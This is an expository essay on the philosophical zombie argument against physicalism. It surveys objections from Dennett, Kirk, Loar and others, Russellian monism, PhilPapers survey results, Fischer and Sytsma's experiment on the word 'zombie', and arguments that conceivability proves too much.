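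*Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* offers a different objection, that heat and pain are alike. We define pain by how it feels and heat by what it is in the world, but we could define heat by how it feels too. That seems true, but it doesn't help the physicalist much, because the sensation of heat is not in the fire, and we would still have to ask whether it is identical to something in the nervous system, as Kripke asked about pain.

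Kripke said that the usual explanation was not available and that he had not considered every other reply. He did not claim to have refuted physicalism.

### From pain to zombies

Kripke's main target was the claim that pain is identical to a type of physical state. The zombie argument is directed at physicalism in general. Chalmers gives a simple version of it:

1. We can conceive of P being true and Q false.
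2. If we can conceive of this, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

P is the conjunction of all the truths of microphysics, which specify the basic features of every fundamental physical thing in the universe. Q is some truth about consciousness, such as that someone is conscious. A zombie world is a world where P is true and nobody is conscious.

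According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Zombies*, the philosopher G. F. Stout described a zombie world in 1931, before it had that name. In it, human bodies built bridges and spoke in Parliament, although nobody had ever experienced anything. Stout found this incredible and used it to argue against the theory that experiences have no effects.

Q can be about a single moment of experience rather than a whole conscious life. Chalmers says it is enough if you could have had a physical duplicate who, for one moment, saw a slightly different shade at one point in the background. Some objections depend on the strangeness of zombies, such as those about what a zombie means by "pain", and don't obviously apply to this duplicate.

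Physicalists can allow that there is a possible world with all our physical facts and some ghosts, since they claim only that our world contains nothing extra. So either Q must be a truth that would still hold if something were added to the world, such as "someone is conscious", or P must include a clause saying that there is nothing else.

A few philosophers think physicalists can accept that zombies are possible, if something non-physical could prevent a brain from producing consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is inconsistent with the view that conscious states are physical states, since nothing could block a state while leaving that same state in place.

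The premise that whatever we can conceive is possible faces the problem of water and H<sub>2</sub>O. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using the two kinds of possibility in his two-dimensional account:

1. "P and not Q" is ideally conceivable in the primary sense.
2. If so, it is primarily possible, meaning that some possible world verifies it.
3. If it is primarily possible, then either it is secondarily possible, meaning that some possible world satisfies it, or Russellian monism is true.
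4. If it is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
5. Therefore, physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, is the view that matter has an inner nature that physics does not describe, and that consciousness depends on this nature.

The third premise is needed because physicalism is a claim about secondary possibility, namely that P could not have been true without Q. A world that verifies "Water is not H<sub>2</sub>O" contains a different liquid, and a world that verifies "P and not Q" might contain something other than our matter, or lack something other than our consciousness. Kripke's point about pain addresses the second possibility. If whatever feels like consciousness is consciousness, then a world verifies "Nobody is conscious" only if nobody in it is conscious. That leaves the question of whether such a world contains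 our matter, and Russellian monism is one answer to it.

### Is the zombie story coherent?

People often find the idea of zombies perfectly clear when they first hear it. Chalmers called it obvious in 1996, but he recognised that this impression could hide a contradiction, so he gave several supporting arguments. In one of them, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a population of tiny people disables your brain and takes over the work of its neurons, passing signals to each other by phone. You may doubt that anyone would then feel your toothache. The argument requires only that this is an open question even when you know who is phoning whom. It is hard to see why replacing the tiny people with neurons should settle it.

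Functionalists, who think mental states consist in what a system does, can answer that the tiny people would produce a conscious mind. The philosopher Brian Loar doubted that we can even conceive of the tiny people not producing one.

Frank Jackson offers another argument. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned all the physical facts and can work out whatever follows from them. She still doesn't seem to know what it is like to see red. If truths about experience followed from physics by reasoning alone, she could have deduced this one. You could reply that Mary reasons perfectly and lacks only the concept of red experience, which she will acquire when she first sees something red. Chalmers answers that even with that concept, she could not always deduce from physics what other people experience.

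Chalmers argues that physics describes structure and change, from which you can deduce only more structure and change. Consciousness would follow only if the word "conscious" meant something about how a system functions, and he thinks it does not.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people mistakenly believe they have imagined zombies. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) criticises Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger for saying that zombies would be very unlikely to develop words for mental states. Zombies behave exactly as we do, so if we were likely to develop such words, they were too. Dennett calls a zombie that keeps track of its own states a "zimbo". A zimbo would pass any interview we could pass. When asked, it reports pains, complains about how awful they are, and wonders why they have to hurt.

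Dennett asks anyone who claims to see a difference between conscious people and zombies to check that they are not merely describing the difference between zimboes and simpler zombies. He suspects they will find no further difference. In his view, consciousness is a large collection of abilities to take in and use information, so it can't be removed while those abilities remain, just as someone's health can't be removed while all their bodily functions remain intact.

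Dennett is right that writers who defend zombies often misdescribe them. But a careful defender can grant zimboes every ability on his list and still say that they feel nothing. His comparison with health is persuasive only if we can see how these abilities add up to experience, as we can see how working organs add up to health, and the defender denies that we can. Dennett admitted that he could not prove his diagnosis a priori.

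Some critics argue that we cannot positively conceive of zombies, because we picture a body and just leave the consciousness out. Chalmers replies that imagining a world without consciousness is no harder than imagining one without angels. This is a fair answer to anyone who says we can never imagine an absence. It doesn't answer Dennett, though, because an angel would be separate from the physical world, and he thinks consciousness is not.

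### Zob's feet

Robert Kirk argued in the 1970s that zombies are possible, but he later came to think that the idea contains a contradiction. His *Zapping the Zombies* starts from the claim that anyone who can conceive of zombies must also be able to conceive of people who consist of a body and a set of experiences, where the body causes the experiences and the experiences cause nothing. Epiphenomenalism is the theory that we are like this.

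Kirk objects that these people would have to be able to think about their experiences, as we do when we compare the tastes of two wines. Comparing tastes involves storing and retrieving information. Inert experiences cannot do that, so the body must do all of it. He then asks what would make the body's activity *about* the experiences.

Kirk imagines that he has a zombie twin called Zob. Because of an odd change in the laws of nature, the visual processes in Zob's brain produce moving pictures on the soles of his feet, which match what Kirk sees. Zob never looks at his feet, so his thoughts are not about the pictures. Inert experiences would be like these pictures. The brain would cause them and they would match what happens in it, but they would have no effect on it. People with inert experiences therefore could not think about them, although these people were supposed to be conscious as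 we are. Kirk concludes that this description is incoherent, and that the idea of a zombie is too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers answers that we are acquainted with our experiences, and that this close relation doesn't depend on their having effects. Zob has no such relation to the pictures on his feet. The word "acquaintance" seems to name the relation without explaining it, but Kirk needs a contradiction, and an unexplained relation isn't one. A defender could also deny that the body does all the thinking, and hold that a thought about the taste of a wine partly consists of the experience itself.

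Eliezer Yudkowsky's forum essay *Zombies Redacted* also objects to the idea that consciousness has no causal power. One reader replied that the zombie argument is an argument against physicalism, not for epiphenomenalism, and Chalmers makes the same point in more detail. Many physicalists think that zombies are conceivable and that experiences affect behaviour. A dualist who believes that a non-physical mind moves the body can accept both claims. On that view, a physical duplicate without a mind would presumably have large gaps in the causes of its behaviour, which is strange but not incoherent.

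Katalin Balog objects that zombie philosophers would give the zombie argument too, and its conclusion would be false in their world, where physicalism is true. So their argument has a false premise, and Balog infers that ours does as well. Chalmers replies that their false premise is the assumption that someone is conscious, which is true in our case. This seems a good reply if a zombie's word "conscious" means what Chalmers thinks it means. Balog holds that some of the zombies' sentences would mean something different from ours.

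David Braddon-Mitchell suggests that people confuse conceiving that zombies are *possible* with conceiving of zombies. On his view, "consciousness" may refer to something non-physical if anything suitable exists, and otherwise to a physical property. In that case we can conceive that zombies are possible, because we can conceive that dualism is true. But if we suppose that our world is purely physical, we cannot conceive of zombies in it. He points out that if an oracle told us the world was purely physical, we would not conclude that nobody was conscious. Chalmers agrees that we would react this way, but he thinks we would do so because our own experience tells us that we are conscious, not because of what the word means.

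### Conceivable but impossible

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They hold that the physical facts necessitate consciousness. If they are right, "If P, then Q" is a strong necessity, a truth that every possible world verifies but that nobody can know a priori.

The best-known defence of this view appeals to phenomenal concepts, which we use to think about our experiences in terms of what they are like. You use one when you smell coffee and think "that smell". According to this defence, these concepts are so unlike scientific ones that reasoning cannot connect the two, even if both refer to the same thing in the brain. Zombies would therefore seem possible even if they were impossible.

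Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin say that we conceive of experiences and of physical processes with different mental faculties. Chalmers replies that we probably conceive of colours and shapes by different processes too, but nobody concludes that red squares are impossible. Kripke's account of heat, by contrast, showed how something impossible could seem possible. A physicalist can reply that we have no reason to suspect that red squares are impossible, but some reason to identify experiences with brain processes, since both experiences and the brain processes that accompany them seem to affect our behaviour. On this view, Hill and McLaughlin's account only has to explain why the identity seems false.

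Loar gave a more detailed account, in which phenomenal concepts work by recognition. You might, for example, learn to recognise a sort of cactus without knowing its scientific name. If you later read about it in a botany book, you would have two concepts of the same plant, and reasoning alone would not tell you that they matched.

The comparison is imperfect, because you recognise the cactus by how it looks, and a different plant could have looked the same. Loar agreed with Kripke that we don't pick out pain indirectly like this. Chalmers objects that this removes the feature that allowed the two cactus concepts to refer to the same thing. He thinks that in every other case where two concepts pick out their referents directly and reasoning cannot connect them, they refer to different things. Loar's answer, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the world, not our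 concepts, determines what properties there are, so physicalists can fairly ask why two concepts should require two properties.

Chalmers also has a general argument against all such defences. Let C be whatever is supposed to be special about how we think about experience. If we can conceive of P being true without C, then physics does not explain C. If we cannot, then zombies have C too, so C does not explain why we know about consciousness and they do not. Physicalists who use these defences can accept that we can conceive of P without C and reply that C may still be physical, as they already say about pain. That reply is consistent, but it means that appealing to C cannot convince anyone who doubts their view of pain.

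### Do strong necessities need an excuse?

Chalmers thinks a strong necessity linking brains to consciousness would be unlike any necessity we have good reason to accept. It would be a basic fact with no explanation, and he thinks basic facts that we can discover only by experience are laws of nature, which could have been different. He adds that some strong necessities would not help the physicalist even if they existed. For example, if a non-physical God existed necessarily, the physical facts would necessitate God's existence, but God would still not be physical.

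Goff and Papineau, in *What's Wrong with Strong Necessities?*, reply that such necessities are unproblematic. "Cicero" and "Tully" are names for the same Roman. Perhaps each name refers to him without giving its users any other information, in which case we can conceive that Cicero was not Tully although this is true in no possible world. Chalmers answers that someone who wonders whether Cicero was Tully is supposing that the two names lead back, through earlier speakers, to different men, and that there is a possible world where they do.

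Goff and Papineau think that exchanging examples will not settle the matter. Even if every other necessity fits Chalmers's account, consciousness may be an exception because of something special about how we refer to experiences. They go on to defend strong necessities in different ways.

Papineau argues that what is possible has nothing to do with what is conceivable. He was born in Como and could have been born elsewhere, but if Kripke is right about origins, he could not have had a different father. Reasoning alone does not rule out a different birthplace or a different father, while reasoning from the actual facts rules out both. So conceivability does not explain why only the birthplace could have been different. Papineau suggests that the explanation lies in how the causal history of the world could have gone.

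This is a good objection to the idea that possibility is just a kind of conceivability, but it doesn't give physicalists the example they need. A world whose marked individual has a different father verifies "My father is not Owen", so the necessity is of the same type as the one about water. Tying possibility to causes is also risky, because a dualist who thinks that brains produce consciousness by a law of nature might then agree that zombies are impossible, and physicalists would need another way to state their view. Papineau doubts that metaphysical possibility would shrink to physical possibility in this way, but he does not set out a full theory. Chalmers asks anyone who separates possibility from conceivability how we could know that there are many possible worlds and not one, or 37.

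Goff holds that whatever we conceive is possible as long as we know what we are conceiving of. Someone who has the concept of a sphere knows what it is for something to be spherical, but someone can have the concept "David's favourite shape" without knowing what it is for something to have that shape. If the concept of pain is like "David's favourite shape", zombies can be conceivable but impossible. Goff thinks that we do know what pain is when we think about it in the ordinary way, and he uses his principle to argue against physicalism. Loar could accept that we pick out pain directly, but he would deny that doing so reveals whether it is physical.

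### Allen and Cumpa on conceiving

Chalmers believes that properties could have had different causal powers. Allen and Cumpa argue in *The Necessity of Conceivability* that this conflicts with his account of conceivability. If Alicia, an ideal reasoner, can conceive of zombies, then Carlos, an ideal reasoner in another possible world, must be able to conceive of them too. If he could rule them out a priori, Alicia's reasoning would have a flaw. So what is ideally conceivable must be the same in every world.

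But conceiving is something that a mind does, presumably through causes and effects. If causal powers are contingent, the properties that enable Alicia to conceive of zombies fail to do so in some other world. Allen and Cumpa think it would be an implausible coincidence if every world with ideal reasoners happened to contain some other properties that did the job. They say that Chalmers has three ways out:

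- He could make an exception and say that the causal powers behind conceiving are necessary. They call this ad hoc.
- He could say that all causal powers are necessary. On several theories of this kind the zombie argument fails.
- He could say that conceiving doesn't work through causes at all. He would then have to describe how it does work, and if the process were not physical, the argument would be assuming that physicalism is false.

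On Chalmers's definition, ideal conceivability concerns which justifications better reasoning could not defeat, but the objection seems to treat it as a fact about what goes on in minds. For comparison, it is a priori that 8,633 is not prime, and this does not depend on a law that makes brains divide correctly in every world. If the same brain processes led to mistakes in another world, the people there would not be ideal reasoners. The agreement among ideal reasoners is not a coincidence, because we would not call them ideal if they disagreed.

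### The Russellian escape

Someone who accepts that a possible world verifies the zombie story can still deny that a world with our kind of matter satisfies it. Physics describes what mass does, such as making things resist acceleration and attract one another, but not what the property itself is. If a different property, schmass, did all this in another world, that world could verify P, because everything there would fit the descriptions in physics. But it would not satisfy P if "mass" refers to the property that has this role in our world.

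Russellian monists can therefore say that the worlds that verify the zombie story contain schmass or something like it. According to Chalmers, the hidden properties of our own matter might be simple experiences, or they might be "protophenomenal", meaning that they are not experiences but make up experiences when arranged in the right way. Either way, when we conceive of zombies, we hold the structure of the physical world fixed but overlook its inner nature. Chalmers accepts that his argument doesn't rule out Russellian monism, so he includes it in the conclusion.

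Whether Russellian monism counts as physicalism depends on what "physical" means. Daniel Stoljar distinguishes the properties that physical theory describes from the underlying properties of physical objects. If the underlying ones count as physical, a Russellian monist can say that the full physical facts necessitate consciousness. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the view doesn't explain why the underlying properties in our world give rise to consciousness while those that play the same role in a zombie world do not. The entry also describes an argument by Goff that the appeal to underlying properties does not answer. He asks us to conceive of ghosts, which have experiences but no physical nature at all, and so have no underlying physical properties for us to overlook.

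The view that properties have their causal powers necessarily supports a similar reply. Allen and Cumpa describe a version on which every property is both a power and a quality, so nothing could have our physical properties without the qualities that go with them. Some philosophers think that if this is true, an ideal reasoner could rule zombies out. Others hold only that the law connecting brains with consciousness is necessary. Chalmers replies that this view is a kind of dualism, because a law connecting two properties doesn't make them one property, even if the law is necessary.

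Another objection compares facts about consciousness with facts about what time it is now. You could know every objective fact about the universe and not know that it is now 8 p.m., but we don't infer from this that the time is an extra, non-physical fact. Chalmers answers that an outside observer wouldn't have this kind of ignorance. A historian who knew all the physical facts would lack no information about what time it was for you, but might still not know what it was like for Mary to see red.

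### What each answer costs

| Position | Response to the argument | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett and functionalists about the word "conscious" | Zombies are not conceivable | They must show that nothing is left to explain once we have explained what a mind does |
| Kirk | Zombies are not conceivable | He must show that inert experiences are contradictory, not just peculiar |
| Loar, Hill and McLaughlin, and Papineau | Zombies are conceivable, but no possible world verifies the story | They must accept a necessity that reasoning could never reveal |
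| Russellian monists | A possible world verifies the story, but no world with our kind of matter satisfies it | They must accept hidden properties and leave their link to consciousness unexplained |
| Dualists | Physicalism is false | They must say how a non-physical mind fits into the physical world |

Dualists also face a considerable problem. There is good evidence that physical events, including the movements of our bodies, have physical causes. If those causes are sufficient, non-physical experiences have no effect on what we do, and you would have reached for the aspirin whether or not your head hurt. A dualist can avoid this by saying that physical causes alone are not sufficient and that experiences also move our bodies, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this conflicts with the evidence.

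## What surveys and experiments show about zombie judgements

Chalmers finds the idea of a zombie plainly coherent, while Dennett thinks that people who share this impression have misjudged what they imagined. To find out how common the impression is and what produces it, researchers have surveyed professional philosophers and asked people without philosophical training what a physical duplicate described in a story would be like.

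### How professional philosophers answer

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers (23%) completed. Those invited were regular staff of philosophy departments in six mainly English-speaking countries, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. About 80% of respondents described their tradition as analytic.

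One question asked whether zombies are inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, or metaphysically possible. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give the answers of 1,610 philosophers, leaving out 175 who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough:

| Answer | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16.4% |
| Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 36.5% |
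| Metaphysically possible | 24.4% |
| Other | 24.2% |

(The total is slightly over 100% because people could endorse more than one answer.)

The most popular answer among the philosophers surveyed is that zombies are conceivable but not metaphysically possible. These philosophers accept the zombie argument's first premise but reject the step from conceivability to possibility. More than twice as many reject the argument at that step as reject the first premise.

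On a separate question about the mind, 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32% (556 philosophers) towards non-physicalism. Only 393 philosophers said that zombies are metaphysically possible, so at least 163 of the non-physicalists did not say this. Some may be Russellian monists, and others may have different reasons for thinking that the mind is not physical.

The question did not define "conceivable". A philosopher who had merely failed to find a contradiction in the idea of zombies could give the same answer as one who had imagined a zombie world in detail, although the second would have better evidence that zombies are possible.

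In the first survey, in 2009, 35.6% said that zombies are conceivable but not possible, 23.3% that they are possible and 16.0% that they are inconceivable, according to Gizmodo's list of the results. These figures look almost the same as those for 2020, but the 2009 survey covered only 99 departments and counted people who skipped a question under "other". To compare the two years fairly, Bourget and Chalmers looked at 100 similar departments in 2020 and counted the answers as they had in 2009. The ten largest shifts were all at least 3.1 percentage points, and none was in an answer about zombies.

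Bourget and Chalmers do not offer their survey results as a guide to which views are true, because they think it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on the truth.

### The film monster in the word

Perhaps some people find zombies conceivable partly because of the word "zombie". Fischer and Sytsma tested this suggestion in *Zombie Intuitions* (2021). They started from findings that people automatically infer typical features from words and drop these inferences if the context rules them out. For example, people who hear "tomato" think of something red, and speakers usually mention the colour only when it is unusual, as in "the green tomato".

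Fischer and Sytsma argue that we don't always manage to set aside the zombies of films when we think about philosophical zombies. In a random sample of American English, over 80% of uses of "zombie" referred to the film monster, which people associate with rotting flesh, a lifeless face, attacks on humans and a lack of conscious experience. A philosopher who says that zombies look and behave exactly like us keeps the lack of experience but rules out the other features. Because the features of a stereotype reinforce one another in memory, the reader cannot fully suppress the ones that were ruled out. Fischer and Sytsma call this the linguistic salience bias.

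They also found that people normally infer that a being is conscious if it has a body like ours and behaves as we do. If the bias is real, the word "zombie" should weaken that inference and lead more people to accept that a perfect physical duplicate could lack consciousness.

In a pre-study, Fischer and Sytsma checked whether people without philosophical training could judge the conceivability of zombies. Anyone who understands the question should find a story less conceivable the more contradictory they find it, but the two ratings showed no significant negative correlation. A quarter of the participants were neutral on both questions. Another quarter agreed with both or disagreed with both, for instance by calling the story conceivable and contradictory.

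The main experiment used an adapted version of Chalmers's test for positive conceivability, in which someone imagines a situation and judges whether a statement is true in it.

### The experiment

Participants read that future scientists can scan a person's body molecule by molecule and build an exact physical copy. The copy's body, brain and behaviour are just like the original's, but "all is dark inside", a phrase Chalmers used to describe zombies in 1996. Half the participants read a version that called the copy a "zombie", and the others read one that called it a "duplicate". All participants then rated statements about the copy on a scale from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree).

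Fischer and Sytsma used Google advertisements for a free personality test to recruit 638 native English speakers who were raised in North America and had little or no training in philosophy. Only 247 of them paid enough attention and did not misremember what the story said about the copy's brain and behaviour. Fischer and Sytsma say that excluding the rest did not affect their key findings.

Even these 247 included people who gave a neutral answer when asked whether the copy had the same brain or behaved differently. To conceive of a philosophical zombie, you have to accept that it is physically and behaviourally just like a person. The strictest test therefore used only the 188 people who clearly accepted this. The table gives the share of them who *disagreed* with each statement about consciousness:

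| Statement | Copy called a "zombie" (93 people) | Copy called a "duplicate" (95 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

Roughly 30–40% of people took the copy to be a physical duplicate without consciousness when the story called it a zombie, compared with 15–20% when the story called it a duplicate. Fischer and Sytsma set the fourth statement aside because many participants seemed not to understand it. They conclude that the word "zombie" accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies, and that most of these participants could not positively conceive of zombies.

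The groups were small, so 20% of the "duplicate" group is only 19 people. The significance tests also checked only for a difference in the predicted direction. If we allow for a difference in either direction, the gaps for the second and third statements remain significant, but the gap for the first falls short of the usual threshold (p is about 0.08 instead of 0.04). The overall pattern is still fairly convincing because the larger group of 247 also attributed less consciousness to the "zombie" on average.

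The philosopher Anthony Peressini had found even lower figures in 2014, when he asked undergraduates directly about possibility. Fischer and Sytsma report that 8% thought a medical procedure could remove your inner experience but leave your brain and behaviour unchanged. 12% thought there could be a person physically and behaviourally identical to you who had no inner experience.

### Which question did people answer?

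The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's "Zombie Intuitions"* contains comments from four philosophers and a reply from Fischer and Sytsma. In *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, Chalmers accepts that the word "zombie" makes people more likely to say that consciousness is absent. He finds this unsurprising, since philosophers use the word to mean a duplicate that is not conscious.

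According to Chalmers, the two versions of the story involve different questions. Leaving aside the sentence about darkness, one question is whether a zombie duplicate of you would be conscious, and he answers "No, by definition". The other is whether a duplicate of you would be conscious, and he would answer yes, because in any world much like ours it would be. A dualist who thinks that brains produce consciousness by a law of nature should say the same. The zombie argument depends on whether a duplicate without consciousness is conceivable, which neither question addresses.

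Fischer and Sytsma have a partial defence. Their participants did not know the philosophers' definition, and the story introduced "zombie" only as a label for an exact physical copy. People also agreed more strongly that the "zombie" would have typical monster features, such as a rotting body, though nothing in the philosophical definition supports this. So associations with the film monster did affect their judgements. But this doesn't show that the same associations explain why philosophers find zombies conceivable. Chalmers points out that philosophers had long made the same argument with other labels, such as "absent qualia" and "imitation man", and that it seemed no less effective.

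The sentence about darkness was meant to make both versions describe a being without consciousness. Liu (2022), in *All is Dark Inside*, doubts that participants understood it. When Chalmers used the phrase, he had just said that a zombie has no conscious experience, so his readers knew what the darkness stood for. The story in the experiment never mentions experience, and "dark" can also mean sinister or gloomy. Fischer and Sytsma found in one of their own preliminary studies that participants attributed conscious experiences to beings that were "all dark inside", and suggested that these participants took the phrase to mean "full of bad thoughts and feelings".

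Someone who said that the duplicate would be conscious may therefore have missed the point of the metaphor, or they may have understood it but been unable to make sense of a perfect duplicate without consciousness. Only the second reaction would be evidence that zombies are hard to conceive of, and the ratings do not distinguish the two.

Fischer and Sytsma anticipated the objection and replied that Peressini's wording was literal and produced even fewer positive answers. Liu answers that Peressini asked whether such beings are possible, which people may have taken to mean possible under the laws of nature. She is right that this makes his figures hard to use, since many dualists would also say that nobody could remove your experience without changing your brain.

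The story used a metaphor because, if it had stated outright that the copy was not conscious, participants could have agreed simply from recognising the statement, without considering whether it fitted the rest of the story. Liu thinks the metaphor went too far the other way. She suggests telling people that, when it comes to the copy's mind, it is as if the lights are on but nobody is home. We normally say this of someone who is stupid or absent-minded, and Liu relies on the rest of the story to cancel that meaning. But if Fischer and Sytsma are right about "zombie", people do not always set aside a familiar meaning when the context cancels it.

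In *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, Frankish (2022) suggests that the word "duplicate" may also be biased. He distinguishes a *bare* duplicate, which shares only a person's physical properties, from a *rich* one, which also has whatever normally accompanies those properties under the laws of nature. To conceive of a zombie, someone has to imagine a bare duplicate and be ready to suppose that the laws are different. Frankish compares this to imagining a duplicate of fire that does not burn. The story did not specify which kind the copy was, and many people may have imagined a rich one. This is perhaps the most useful of the comments, because researchers could test it by adding to the story that the laws connecting brains with experience might not hold.

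Edouard Machery wrote the fourth comment. According to the Brains Blog, the exchange, including the authors' reply, partly addressed how to study conceivability when readers may fail to combine information from different parts of a story.

### What lay judgements can show

At most, the experiment measures prima facie conceivability for its participants. Fischer and Sytsma argue that this is still a problem for the zombie argument, because its defenders rely on a judgement they take to be widely shared. They add that the 15–20% who accepted a duplicate without consciousness seem no better placed to judge than the majority. Better-educated participants were no more likely to accept it, although more religious ones were slightly more likely. In their view, a small minority with little evidence of its own should defer when most people, judging independently, disagree.

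The comparison doesn't test the effect of training in philosophy, because all the participants had very little of it. It also doesn't show that most participants found zombies inconceivable in Yablo's sense, because they judged only one imagined copy. Those who said that this copy would be conscious might still have been able to imagine another that was not.

A majority also cannot settle what ideal reasoning would reveal. Most people probably see nothing wrong with the story of the Grim Reapers until someone shows them the contradiction. Likewise, a proof that zombies involve a contradiction would outweigh any number of people who found them conceivable. Fischer and Sytsma give a reason to distrust a first impression, but they have not found such a proof. Their result matters most to philosophers who have no other support for the premise that zombies are conceivable. Chalmers offers other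 support, such as the argument that physics describes only structure and change, and that argument does not depend on the word "zombie".

Fischer and Sytsma extend their criticism to the PhilPapers figures, because the survey question used the word "zombies". They report that professional philosophers show the same bias with other words. A survey could easily check whether the bias affects this question by asking half the philosophers about "physical duplicates without consciousness" instead.

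Fischer and Sytsma also cite studies of whether people think that science can explain experience. In Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo's study, only 7% disagreed that science could one day fully explain headaches. Rodrigo Diaz asked about more specific claims, such as that the feeling of pain is just activity in a part of the brain, and 20–25% disagreed. Among philosophers, by contrast, 62% of the 998 who answered a PhilPapers question said that there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, usually understood as the problem of explaining why physical processes come with experience at all. Fischer and Sytsma infer that philosophical arguments, rather than common sense, create the impression of such a problem. They may be right, but people can come to see a real difficulty by studying an argument, as Frege did when he read Russell's letter.

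Frankish, a physicalist, would like philosophers to stop using the word "zombie", but he doubts that better experiments would reveal much about consciousness itself. If people agreed that a bare duplicate would have no experience, he thinks this would show that we conceive of consciousness as non-physical, and we would still need a reason to believe that this conception is accurate. He notes that scientists have often overturned or revised ordinary conceptions of natural phenomena. Likewise, he says, if people could make no sense of a bare duplicate without experience, we would learn that they conceive of consciousness as physical, and they could be wrong.

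## Arguments that conceivability proves too much

Even if zombies are conceivable, the zombie argument still needs the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible. Some philosophers attack this principle by looking for two claims that both seem conceivable but cannot both be possible. If both claims were conceivable, the principle would imply that both are possible, which is a contradiction. So either at least one of the claims only seems conceivable or the principle is false.

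The argument needs a claim that, if true in one possible world, would determine what is true in every world. Most incompatible claims don't do this, so both can be possible. For example, John could have kept a canary, and he could have kept no pets at all, because these are true in different worlds.

### A being that exists in every possible world

Descartes argued that God must exist, because a supremely perfect being that did not exist would lack a perfection. In a paper of 1684, Leibniz replied that this shows only that God exists *if* such a being is possible, which has to be proved first. We seem to understand the idea of a fastest possible motion, for example. But if a wheel's rim turned with this motion, the end of a spoke lengthened beyond the rim would move faster than the rim, so the rim's motion would not be the fastest possible.

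Physicists now think that the speed of light is a top speed. This doesn't conflict with Leibniz's reasoning, because Leibniz assumes that we could always lengthen a spoke without slowing the wheel. The actual laws of nature rule this out, so even this short proof of impossibility depends on an assumption that is easy to miss.

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave the best-known modern version of the argument for God in *The Nature of Necessity* (1974). In his terms, a being is maximally excellent in a world if it is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect there. It is maximally great if it is maximally excellent in every possible world. In S5, the same worlds are possible whichever world you start from, so the argument is short:

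1. A maximally great being is possible. So one exists in some possible world, *w*.
2. By definition, that being is maximally excellent in every world that is possible from the standpoint of *w*.
3. In S5, our world is one of these. So a maximally excellent being actually exists.

You can also start from the opposite possibility:

1. It is possible that there is no maximally great being. So there is a possible world, *v*, without one.
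2. Suppose that some world did contain such a being. It would be maximally excellent in every world, including *v*.
3. In S5, it would then be maximally great in *v* too, which contradicts line 1. So no world contains such a being, and it is impossible.

Both arguments are valid, so at most one of the premises is true. Plantinga recognised this and claimed only that it is reasonable to accept the first premise, and therefore the conclusion, not that he had proved God exists. Leibniz had tried to do more, arguing that perfections are simple, positive qualities, so none could conflict with another.

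Yablo argued against the principle that conceivability guarantees possibility. It seems conceivable that a necessary being exists and also conceivable that none does. The principle implies that both are possible, which leads to a contradiction.

### Can we conceive of a claim about all worlds?

Rejecting S5, as Salmón does because of the ship whose builders could have changed ten planks but not twenty, isn't enough to avoid the contradiction, which doesn't need all of S5. Suppose we can conceive that a perfect being exists in every world, and also that no world contains one. If whatever is possibly necessary is true, it follows that a perfect being exists and that none does. That step requires only that if one world is possible relative to another, the reverse also holds, and the ship gives us no reason to doubt this. Richard Chappell's *Chapter Two* (2006), a draft thesis chapter, adds that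 giving up S5 would hardly help the principle's defenders, because if what is possible depended on which world is actual, we would need experience to find out what is possible.

A second reply is to limit the principle to claims about what a world contains, excluding claims about what is possible or necessary. Both Chappell and Chalmers regard this as defensible. The zombie argument would be unaffected, because "P and not Q" describes the contents of one world.

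Chalmers prefers to keep the principle unrestricted and to deny that a necessary God is conceivable. He admits it is not obvious that we can rule out such a being a priori, but he can form no clear conception of it. Imagining an all-knowing, all-powerful being is not too hard, but to conceive that it exists *necessarily*, you must conceive that it exists in every possible world, even though you can conceive of a world without it. Chalmers says this amounts to conceiving that the principle is false.

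Chappell explains why this might be impossible. On his account, we conceive of individual situations, and we can conceive of a claim about all worlds only by considering the situations one by one. If you can imagine a single godless world, you still have to count it when you consider whether God exists necessarily. Chappell concedes that an opponent may say this begs the question by assuming that the range of possible worlds matches the range of conceivable situations.

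Even so, it seems easier to imagine that no god exists than that a necessarily existing perfect being does. You can imagine a world that contains one particle and nothing else, and in that world no god exists. If you imagine a perfect being creating the stars, nothing you imagine shows whether the being also exists in every other world. Stipulating that it does only repeats the claim, like adding "and the expert is right" to a story about an expert's verdict on Goldbach's conjecture. So this argument is a weak objection to CP+, Chalmers's principle linking what someone could coherently imagine to what is possible.

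The objection from a necessary God is a more serious problem for CP−, Chalmers's principle that whatever ideal reasoning cannot rule out is possible. To defend CP−, Chalmers must say that an ideal reasoner could rule out a necessary God. He thinks that CP− is a priori, so anything that conflicts with it can be ruled out a priori too. This is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts the principle. Chalmers himself counts claims about all worlds, along with the continuum hypothesis, among the most serious challenges to it.

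### Anti-zombies

Peter Marton and Scott Sturgeon applied the same strategy to consciousness. It seems conceivable that physicalism is true, and physicalism is a claim about all possible worlds. So if conceivability guarantees possibility, it is possibly necessary that consciousness exists if the physical facts hold, and by S5 it is necessary. Chalmers can give the same reply he gives to the argument about God. Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, tries to avoid that reply with a case that concerns only one world.

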